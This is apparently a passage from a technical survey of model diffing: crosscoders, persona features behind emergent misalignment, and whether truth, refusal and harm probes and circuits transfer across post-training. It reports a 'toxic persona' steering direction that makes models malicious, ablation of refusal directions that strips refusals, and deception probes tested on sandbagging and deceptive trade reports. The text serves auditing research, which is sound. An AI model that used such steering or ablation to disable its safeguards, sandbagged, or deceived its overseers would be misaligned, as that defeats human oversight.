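A dictionary trained only on the base model is a poor tool for finding new features, because it can describe the chat model only in terms of old ones. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a method that treats the two models equally. A crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same token, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$, and computes one activity for each feature $j$:

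$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}+e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}+b_j\big).$$

It then reconstructs each model's activations with that model's own directions (leaving out constant terms):

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

In the original version, training minimises

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}}-\hat{h}^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert h^{\text{chat}}-\hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

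The last term is an L1 penalty, which keeps most features inactive. If a feature plays no part in the base model, its base direction should shrink to zero, so researchers classify features by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

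A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature. A value above 0.9 means the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction, and such features are usually called "chat-only".

### Shared features that look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can make a feature appear to be chat-only when both the base and chat models contain it.

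The first is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has activity 1 and a true strength of $a$ in one of the models. Training minimises $(a-r)^2+\lambda r$, where $r$ is the length of that model's direction. This gives $r=a-\lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=1$, a feature of strength 2 in the chat model gets a direction of length 1.5, but the same feature at strength 0.4 in the base model gets length zero. The crosscoder then labels the feature chat-only, and its contribution to the base model becomes part of the reconstruction error.

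The second is latent decoupling, in which two entries split one shared feature. A single shared entry with activity $f$ incurs a penalty of $f(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert)$. A base-only entry and a chat-only entry, both with activity $f$, incur the same total penalty, $f\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+f\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert$, so the penalty doesn't favor the accurate description. When the two models use a concept on overlapping but different sets of texts, an accurate description needs three entries (one for both models and one for each alone), while the misleading one needs only two.

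To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and ask how well its chat direction explains the base model's activations. They find the scale

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2,$$

compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way, and take the ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. Suppose a feature is equally active on 100 tokens, and the chat model has the concept on all of them. If the base model has it at the same strength on 60 and not at all on the other 40, then $\nu$ is 0.6. A feature that is truly specific to the chat model should score near 0. Fitting the scale to the crosscoder's base reconstruction or to its error, instead of the full activations, tells decoupling from shrinkage.

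The proposed remedy replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features over a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. This removes the pressure that shrinks weak directions towards zero length. It also discourages splitting a shared feature, because the split feature would take up two of the fixed number of places instead of one.

The table shows how many features each method assigned only to the second model of a pair, and how many of those labels were false by the criterion $\nu>0.6$.

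| Pair | L1: exclusive features | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

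An auditor who used the original L1 crosscoder on Gemma would have concluded that chat tuning added thousands of features. A BatchTopK crosscoder finds only 134 out of 73,728. Stricter labeling isn't the only difference, because among the 3,176 features that each crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chat model, 301 of BatchTopK's passed a strict test of specificity, compared with 13 of L1's.

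In the last row, neither method found convincing evidence of new features after reinforcement learning. But the starting model had already learned to reason from another model's outputs, so the comparison covers only what the extra training added. By September 2026, BatchTopK had become a common choice for comparing models, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adopts it for the reasons Minder and colleagues gave.

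### What stays specific to the chat model

The surviving features in Gemma have clear meanings, and many concern the assistant's role. One had an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?" Another was active when a user claimed that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user placed it in Paris. A third tracked the requested level of detail, with an activation of 82.2 for a detailed cake recipe and zero for a one-sentence recipe.

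Several features related to different grounds for refusal. One activated on requests for dangerous instructions but not on an insulting remark about a nationality, while another did the reverse. When Minder and colleagues added the first feature to the model's activations on a question about making cheese, the model produced an objection that the process was complex and needed safety precautions. Adding the second produced a warning about harmful stereotypes. Both replies then gave some information about making cheese.

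About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's markers. A base model has rarely, if ever, been trained on these markers in this role, so the features could be new, or they could be old ones that are now active in a new place. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates in different contexts. Their ratio $\nu$ compares the two models on the same tokens, so if the base model represents false claims in a web forum argument but not in a chat prompt, the feature will still look specific to the chat model.

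Feature drift and a list of chat-specific features can therefore describe the same change. Even the L1 crosscoder gave some evidence of this. In Gemma, it produced 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction, and in about 60% of these pairs the two features were active mainly in different contexts. To test whether a chat-specific feature is new, a researcher would have to search for its direction in the base model's activations on many other kinds of text. Steering the base model with that direction would also help, because a sensible change in the output would suggest that the model's later layers could already use it.

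### The opposite bias

Crosscoders can also miss differences. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, attributes this to competition for dictionary entries. A shared feature reduces the error in two models but takes up only one entry, so when entries are scarce, training fills most of them with shared features. An exclusive feature gets an entry only if it is active very often. In their comparison of a small Claude model with its fine-tuned version, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated texts. When they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 entries for shared features with a lower penalty, most of the exclusive features became interpretable and related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

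BatchTopK doesn't remove this bias. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, and an exclusive one reduces it by 1.0 in one model. BatchTopK favors the shared feature because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the exclusive one matters more to its own model. Selecting features separately for each model produced more chat-only features, but also more false ones caused by decoupling. The BatchTopK counts in the table may therefore be too low.

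Two crosscoder variants from 2026 reserve part of the dictionary for differences between models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the dictionary in advance into entries for model A, entries for model B and shared entries. On artificial data with known features, this design recovered more of the features exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives. They argue that this is a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking one that turns out to be harmless.

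The design gives an entry in a reserved part no direction in the other model, so its label isn't evidence that the feature is exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore add an independent check, in which they fit a linear map between the models, use it to transfer the feature's direction to the other model, and compare the effects of steering each model with its version of the direction. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared 36 versions of the divided design with 12 standard crosscoders on a model trained with reinforcement learning. Its finding that one feature accounts for the new tool use needs the same kind of check before it counts as evidence for a new feature.

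Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address fine-tuning on a narrow topic, which may change activations too little to affect the reconstruction loss much. If $a$ and $b$ are the activations before and after fine-tuning, they add the term

$$\big\lVert(b-a)-(W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})z_\Delta\big\rVert^2,$$

where $z_\Delta$ contains only the features outside the shared part and the matrices $W$ hold the two models' directions. The crosscoder now has to predict the change itself, and shared features can't help. Across ten narrowly fine-tuned models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, the method found features that controlled the trained behaviour, while earlier crosscoders didn't find any with comparable effects. It did about as well as a simpler method that examines activation differences without a dictionary.

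### Persona features

The best-known case of reuse comes from OpenAI. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data. They applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

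The researchers ranked the features by how much their average activity rose on 44 test prompts, took the top 1,000, and steered the model with each. Ten features had strong effects on misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active in pre-training text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made its answers malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made their answers less malicious. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

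Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training teaches the model many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because that lowers the loss, and the model also takes on their other traits. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers also made it broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a set of example responses, so this result is easier to explain if the model already had a representation of such characters for the reward to strengthen.

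Every feature the method could rank came from pre-training text, so it could hardly have found anything but reuse. The steering results are more important than the ranking because they show that the old features control much of the new behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) strengthens the case for reuse by extracting a persona subspace before any misaligned model exists. When this subspace was completely blocked during training, the misalignment didn't return in a second pass through the data. The paper contrasts this with earlier attempts that used softer penalties, one of which failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Reusing old features may therefore be the easiest way for training to produce new behaviour, but it isn't the only way.

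Similar features also appear across models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the features that changed most in several models after harmful fine-tuning. Most of these features had no obvious connection to alignment, but in every model, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

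It isn't clear how far this extends to full chat tuning. Wang and colleagues expected the representations to stay similar because their fine-tuning was brief, and they note that longer post-training might require crosscoders. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tried a related approach on Gemma 2 2B, using a base-model dictionary to search for chat-specific features, and found none they could interpret. The possible reasons that they suggest include interference from the chat template's markers, a dictionary that was too small, and too large a difference between the base and chat models.

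### What reconstruction quality can reveal

A high reconstruction score shows that a chat model's activations still lie mostly along directions in the base dictionary. This is good evidence that tuning did not change the directions wholesale, and the test can fail, as it clearly did for Gemma v1. But explained variance weights features by their size and frequency, which have little to do with how important a feature is to an auditor. Suppose chat tuning adds a feature that is active on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 10% of the variance there. A dictionary without it would lose only 0.01% of the total variance. Conversely, the 0.2% of Mistral tokens with large norms nearly halved the base dictionary's score.

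A dictionary that explains less variance can still harm the model's output less. On the chat version of Qwen1.5-0.5B, the base dictionary explained much less variance than the chat dictionary, but inserting its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.24, compared with 0.43 for the chat dictionary.

Dumas and colleagues tested the connection with behaviour more directly in Gemma 2 2B. They fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Adding a BatchTopK crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference between the two models' activations closed about 60% of this gap. Adding only the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed about 60%. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because the later layers aren't linear. An SAE trained directly on the activation differences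 closed 88%, although it explained only 82% of the variance in its own training target, compared with 91% for an SAE trained on the chat model.

Chat tuning seems to change when features are active more than it changes the features themselves, and even a perfect reconstruction would not show when each feature is active. A dictionary can reconstruct the model equally well whether its toxic persona feature is active in quotations from villains or in the assistant's own answers. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to record each important feature's activity on the same prompts before and after chat tuning, using the chat template, and then intervene on the feature to test whether it still has the same effect.

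## Probes and circuits under different post-training methods

A dictionary covers many features, but auditors usually care about a few properties, such as whether a model represents a statement as true or a request as harmful. Probes and circuits for these properties test more directly whether post-training mainly connects existing features to new behaviour.

### Where models store facts

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their instruction-tuned versions and with versions that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). To locate factual knowledge, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They patched activations from the true statement into the run on the false one, one layer and token at a time, and mapped how far each patch moved the answer from "FALSE"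 towards "TRUE".

In the Llama family, the maps of the base and post-trained models correlated at 0.979 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The important positions were the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt. The correlations slightly overstate the match because Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero, and cells that are zero in both maps raise the correlation. Individual cells differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

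Du and colleagues also patched activations from one model into the other. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. They conclude that the base model's representations of facts still work after post-training, which also adds new ones. The base model's later layers never learned to use the new ones, which would explain why patching into the base model often fails. The direction that works is more useful to an auditor, because it lets a finding from a base model carry over to the model people use.

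However, a model's behaviour can change even when the components being studied stay the same. Du and colleagues also studied entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence without changing the order of its predictions. Of the ten they identified in each model, eight to ten were the same before and after post-training, so these neurons can't explain why post-trained models differ in confidence from their base models.

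### Truth transfers

Du and colleagues computed truth directions using Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means method. They report that these directions had high cosine similarity across the base, SFT and instruction-tuned versions of Llama. The table shows how accurately probes built from these directions classified each kind of statement after training on the other five.

| Statements about | Base probe on base model | Tuned model's own probe | Base probe on tuned model |
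|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish words | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

On the instruction-tuned model, the probe trained on the base model was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the probe trained on the tuned model, and it was more accurate on three kinds of statement. On four kinds, it was more accurate on the tuned model than on the base model. Post-training may therefore have separated true from false statements more clearly along much the same direction.

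The base model's direction also worked for steering the tuned model. Du and colleagues measured the change each direction caused in the answer as a share of the largest possible change. The base direction achieved 66 to 90%, always within 4 percentage points of the tuned model's own direction. The base direction therefore transferred directly across a change of objective, both as a probe and as an intervention. But all the statements were short and clearly true or false, so the results don't show that the direction would detect a lie in a conversation.

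### Refusal transfers poorly

Du and colleagues also computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They report a very low cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those of the two post-trained models. To compare the directions' effects, they ablated each one on 100 harmful requests and added it on 100 harmless ones. Without intervention, the base version of Llama refused 21% of the harmful requests, the SFT version 99% and the instruction-tuned version 98%. Each refused at most 1% of the harmless requests.

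| Direction from | Applied to | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| Base | SFT | 99% | 85% |
| Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned | 1% | 100% |
| SFT | Instruction-tuned | 36% | 98% |
| Base | Instruction-tuned | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned model. But Du and colleagues cite earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that refusal directions from instruction-tuned models do affect base models.

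One explanation for this asymmetry is that the same calculation measures different things in the two models. It contrasts harmful with harmless prompts, and the base model refuses only about one harmful prompt in five. Much of its direction may therefore represent the content of harmful requests, with only a small component that leads to refusal. Suppose that $c$ represents the content and $u$ triggers a refusal in both models, where $c$ and $u$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Let the two directions be

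$$r_{\text{base}}=c+0.2u,\qquad r_{\text{tuned}}=c+2u .$$

Adding the tuned direction to either model supplies ten times as much of $u$ as adding the base direction. Ablating the base direction leaves $1-0.2^2/1.04\approx96\%$ of $u$, while ablating the tuned direction leaves only $1-2^2/5=20\%$. The tuned direction would therefore work in both models, and the base direction would do little in the tuned one. This problem doesn't arise for truth, because both models have to distinguish true from false statements to answer, so the calculation gives much the same direction in each.

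This explanation doesn't fit every result. Adding the base direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is easier to push towards refusal and that preference training made the instruction-tuned model harder to push. But the SFT model comes from a separate project, Tulu 3, and isn't an earlier stage of the instruction-tuned model, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of preference training. The comparison does show that a refusal direction can transfer fairly well between models that different developers tuned from the same base.

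Part of the low similarity may also come from how Du and colleagues measured the directions. For Llama, they took the direction from the fourth-last token in the base model, the second-last in the SFT model and the last in the instruction-tuned model, choosing the position that worked best in each. For Gemma-2-9B and Qwen1.5-0.5B, they used the same position in both versions. Ablating the base direction in Gemma's tuned version reduced refusals only from 98% to 87%, while ablating the tuned version's own direction eliminated them. In Qwen's tuned version, ablating the base direction reduced refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached with its own direction. Qwen's result is closer to a success, although Du and colleagues count both cases as failures of transfer.

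### Probes for harmful requests

A probe that detects harmful requests doesn't have to find the component that triggers refusal, so it could transfer even where a refusal direction doesn't. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained such probes on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's instruction-tuned version of its base model and to a version fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The prompts came from XSTest, which contrasts safe questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, with unsafe ones that use the same words.

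The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successor models. Yet the probes' AUC, the chance that an unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

Such a rotation does little damage because the old probe still captures most of the separation between the two classes. If the direction rotates by an angle $\theta$ and nothing else changes, the probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of that separation, or 87% at 30 degrees. If the probe's scores are normally distributed and the class averages are three standard deviations apart, losing 13% of the separation lowers the AUC from 0.983 to 0.967. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than the 82 to 86% expected from the rotation alone.

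Distillation rotated the harm direction about as much as it rotated 38 directions unrelated to safety. This suggests a general drift in the representation rather than a change specific to harmfulness.

The probes also transferred to a second set of prompts, but there they wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. A sensitivity to alarming language is therefore part of what transfers. Tsatsos also ran every model without the chat template, so these results don't cover the template's markers, where many of the chat-specific features found by crosscoders are active.

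### What a model represents and what it answers

A probe can stay accurate while the model's answers stop following the property the probe measures. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied this in six base models and their post-trained versions, using the task of judging whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Probes on the text's tokens separated human from AI texts well and transferred from base to post-trained models with little loss, but the models' own answers were poor and often ranked the texts in the wrong order.

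Laubrock measured the answers with $d'$, the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for the two classes. A model biased towards "human" can still have a high $d'$, because the bias shifts both averages equally. A negative value means the evidence points the wrong way. Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average across the model families, but raised it for statements containing "not". In every model, probes could detect almost perfectly whether such statements were true, but several base models didn't use this information when they answered, and post-training corrected that.

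In the two models with public checkpoints from each stage of training, the authorship answers changed during SFT, before any preference training. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and traced the change to weights in the early layers. Patching showed that, from mid-depth onwards, the activations carrying the change were at tokens after the text, such as those in the question. A probe that covers only the text's tokens could therefore miss the change.

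### Three ways to teach refusal

Du and colleagues used models that developers had already tuned with different data and methods. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) made a more controlled comparison by fine-tuning the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They trained one copy of each with ordinary SFT, one with SFT on responses that first explain why a request is safe or harmful, and one with the preference method ORPO.

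The two SFT versions used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset. ORPO needs a rejected response for each preferred one, so it used a different, smaller dataset of 11,179 prompts. Nguyen and colleagues left out online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new training data as it learns, because including it would have made the comparison less controlled.

In all three model families, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from the other methods' directions. The directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO stayed closer to each other than to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Gemma, for example, the cosine between ordinary SFT and ORPO fell only from 0.80 to 0.72 over the later layers. When Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the directions from random subsets of the prompts, they mostly got cosines above 0.9, so the choice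 of prompts doesn't explain the differences.

In Llama and Qwen, the direction's length relative to the average activation peaked between about layers 22 and 30 under ordinary SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network under SFT with reasoning.

The largest difference followed the content of the responses, not the form of the loss, so this is weaker evidence than it first seems that the objective shapes the mechanism. The two kinds of SFT have the same loss and differ only in the text that the model learns to imitate, while ORPO has a different loss and trains on similar responses without the reasoning. ORPO's similarity to ordinary SFT is also unsurprising, because its loss includes the SFT loss.

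Timing may explain some of the gap. After reasoning-based training, Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer, so they may settle on a refusal later than the other versions do. Timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Llama often skipped the reasoning when it refused a plainly harmful request, yet its direction differed most from the others. The directions may also differ because the models refuse different things, even if the underlying mechanism is similar. Gemma refused 36% of safe but alarming-sounding prompts after ordinary SFT and 32% after ORPO, but under 1% after SFT with reasoning.

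Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the components responsible by patching activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones. If $L$ is the difference between the model's scores for the likeliest refusing and complying tokens, a component's effect is

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}}-L_{\text{harmful}}} .$$

An effect of 1 means the patch makes the model respond as it would to the harmless prompt. A negative effect means the component normally reduces refusal.

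In Llama, the strongest component under ordinary SFT was an attention head in layer 30, with an effect of −0.33, compared with −0.20 under SFT with reasoning and −0.15 under ORPO. Under SFT with reasoning, the fully connected block in layer 31 had an effect of 0.90, while under ORPO the effects were spread over several such blocks. In Gemma, many components had similar effects (0.24 to 0.47) under ordinary SFT and ORPO, but the pattern was uneven under SFT with reasoning. In Qwen, fully connected blocks dominated under all three methods. A description of one base model's refusal circuit may therefore not apply to another, even after the same training.

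Some of these circuits are also hard to measure reliably. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts and ranked the components again, the new rankings for Gemma correlated with the original ones at only 0.45 for ordinary SFT and 0.39 for ORPO, compared with 0.93 for SFT with reasoning. A difference between Gemma's ordinary SFT and ORPO rankings could therefore easily be noise. The study also lacks repeated training runs that differ only in random seed, so we can't tell how much of any difference comes from the method. This control matters because Bali and colleagues found that attention heads vary between retrained models even when the objective stays the same.

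### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

Shi, Han and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same 47,000 maths problems in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026). They started from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B and trained crosscoders on the resulting models, including one crosscoder that covered the base, SFT and reinforcement learning versions together. For each feature, they divided the length of its vector in one model by the sum of its lengths in all three. A score near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to that model.

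Most features were shared, but SFT produced many more features with high scores than reinforcement learning and removed more of the base model's features. Shi and colleagues say this is because SFT makes the model imitate a full solution word by word, while reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer and leaves the model free to reach it with features it already has.

SFT and reinforcement learning used the same problems, but the training differed in more than the objective. The SFT model imitated solutions by a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, and its learning rate was 50 times as high. SFT also reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on commonsense questions from 77.6% to 30.1%, while reinforcement learning reduced it only to 76.1%. SFT at a lower learning rate on the model's own correct solutions would be a fairer comparison.

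The feature counts are also less reliable than they look, because Shi and colleagues used the L1 penalty that led earlier crosscoders to label many shared features as exclusive to one model. SFT changed the model more, so it would produce more of these false labels even if it added no new features. The results support the claim that this SFT run changed the features more than this reinforcement learning run did, but they don't establish how many features were new.

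Shi and colleagues also tested which features mattered, using questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement learning model got right. They found 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that became more active on such questions in five different tests. Disabling these features made the reinforcement learning models get 14 to 46% of the selected questions wrong. Strengthening the same features in the base models made them get 13 to 56% right, which suggests that the base models could already use these features.

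But Shi and colleagues don't report the same test with randomly chosen features. The model's top two answers may have been nearly tied on many of the selected multiple-choice questions, in which case any disturbance to the model would change some of those answers.

If reinforcement learning barely changes a model, probes should transfer easily, but that result wouldn't be very informative. Tsatsos found that activations in several models trained only with reinforcement learning after pre-training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Tsatsos therefore left the reinforcement learning models out of the probe tests. A useful test would apply the same probe before and after reinforcement learning that changed the activations about as much as distillation did. Tsatsos's probes did transfer to Llama's instruction-tuned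 version, but that model had both SFT and RLHF, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either method.

Training on reasoning can also give an existing direction a new effect. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) describes a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that makes its distilled reasoning version backtrack, meaning that it stops and revises an earlier step. Adding the same direction to the base model doesn't have this effect, so a researcher who tested it only there would have had no reason to connect it with backtracking.

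### Circuits across instruction tuning

Early work on circuits suggested that fine-tuning mainly strengthens mechanisms the base model already has. Prakash and colleagues (2024) traced how a model tracks which entity has which attribute. According to Tsatsos, they found that the same components do this in both the base model and the fine-tuned one, but more strongly in the fine-tuned one.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) found more mixed results in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They studied anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards an irrelevant number, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 100 questions, each with nine numerical options. Before each question, a sentence about a slot machine gave a low or high number (the anchor). A control prompt replaced the anchor with a string of Xs. The measure $m$ was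 the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the option that matched the anchor.

Owusu and colleagues ranked the connections between components by their estimated effect on $m$ and kept the top 5% as the circuit. To test a circuit $C$, they ran the control prompt but replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the anchored prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

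$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(N)$ comes from the full control run and $m(\varnothing)$ from a run with every connection replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit accounts for the whole effect of the anchor on $m$. A score above 1 means that it overshoots.

The base and instruction-tuned versions shared 64 to 66% of their top connections. The circuits for low and high anchors within a single model shared 66 to 71%, so by this measure instruction tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than switching the anchor did. Kong and colleagues found less overlap between Qwen and a diffusion model converted from it, but their circuits were much smaller, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

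A large overlap didn't guarantee that one version's circuit would work in the other, as the table shows. Random sets of connections of the same size scored about zero.

| Anchor | Model tested | Faithfulness of its own circuit | Faithfulness of the other version's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Qwen, base | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Low | Qwen, tuned | 0.89 | 1.86 |
| Low | Llama, base | 0.68 | 0.41 |
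| Low | Llama, tuned | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| High | Qwen, base | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| High | Qwen, tuned | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| High | Llama, base | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| High | Llama, tuned | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The other version's circuit usually worked well for high anchors but did badly for low anchors in every model, including the tuned Qwen, where it overshot by 86%. Owusu and colleagues also averaged faithfulness over circuits of all sizes, and transfer looked excellent by that measure, at 0.90 to 0.99. But small circuits barely affect this average, because those with fewer than 5% of the connections make up only a twentieth of the range. Even a circuit that recovered nothing until it included half of all connections could score 0.25. The scores for small circuits are more relevant to an auditor who wants a short list of important connections, and they suggest that the list needs checking again after instruction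 tuning.

### New data or a new model

A probe can also fail without any change to the model. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on other kinds of deception in the same model. The AUC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 when it wrote a report about a trade, and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Probes trained on the new scenarios scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained the information, but the original probe used the wrong directions.

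Yoo and Skapars looked for better directions among the 100 principal components that explained most of the variation in the role-playing data. They used labels from each new scenario to pick sets of 8 to 15 components. For insider trading reports and sandbagging, a probe trained only on role-playing but restricted to these components performed nearly as well as the probes trained on the new data.

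They then tried to choose components without new labels. A language model described each component using the examples that scored highest and lowest on it, then judged how well the component would generalise. This closed 78% of the gap for insider trading reports, raising the AUC from 0.706 to 0.881, but only 25% for sandbagging. The original probe had apparently relied on details of the role-playing scenarios, while the more useful components captured the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly.

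Laubrock's training experiment shows a similar failure in a model's answers. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data made the model better at judging who wrote newspaper and textbook passages, but reversed its judgements on chat messages. On the chats, its answers matched the predictions of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the base model. A base-model probe's failures on new data may therefore help predict where the fine-tuned model will answer incorrectly.

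To tell whether a probe fails because of new data or a new training method, a researcher needs to test it on the old and new data in both the old and new models. Suppose a deception probe scores 0.95 on role-playing in the old model and 0.60 on sandbagging in the new one. If it scores 0.61 on sandbagging in the old model, nearly all of the drop comes from the change of data. If it scores 0.90 there, most of the drop comes from the change of model. Du and colleagues' truth probes fit the first pattern. The probe trained on the base model was least accurate on scientific facts, scoring 77% in the base model and 81% in the tuned one, so the kind of statement mattered more than post-training. In such cases, retraining the probe on the new model with the old examples would probably help little, and collecting more varied examples would be better.

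## Models trained to misbehave as test cases

When a detection method finds nothing in a real model, researchers can't tell whether it missed something, because nobody knows what hidden behaviours the model might have. They therefore test such methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a chosen behaviour. Researchers know which behaviour they trained in, so they can count how often a method finds it. But auditors need methods that work on models whose behaviours emerged during ordinary training, so success on model organisms is useful only if it carries over to those models.

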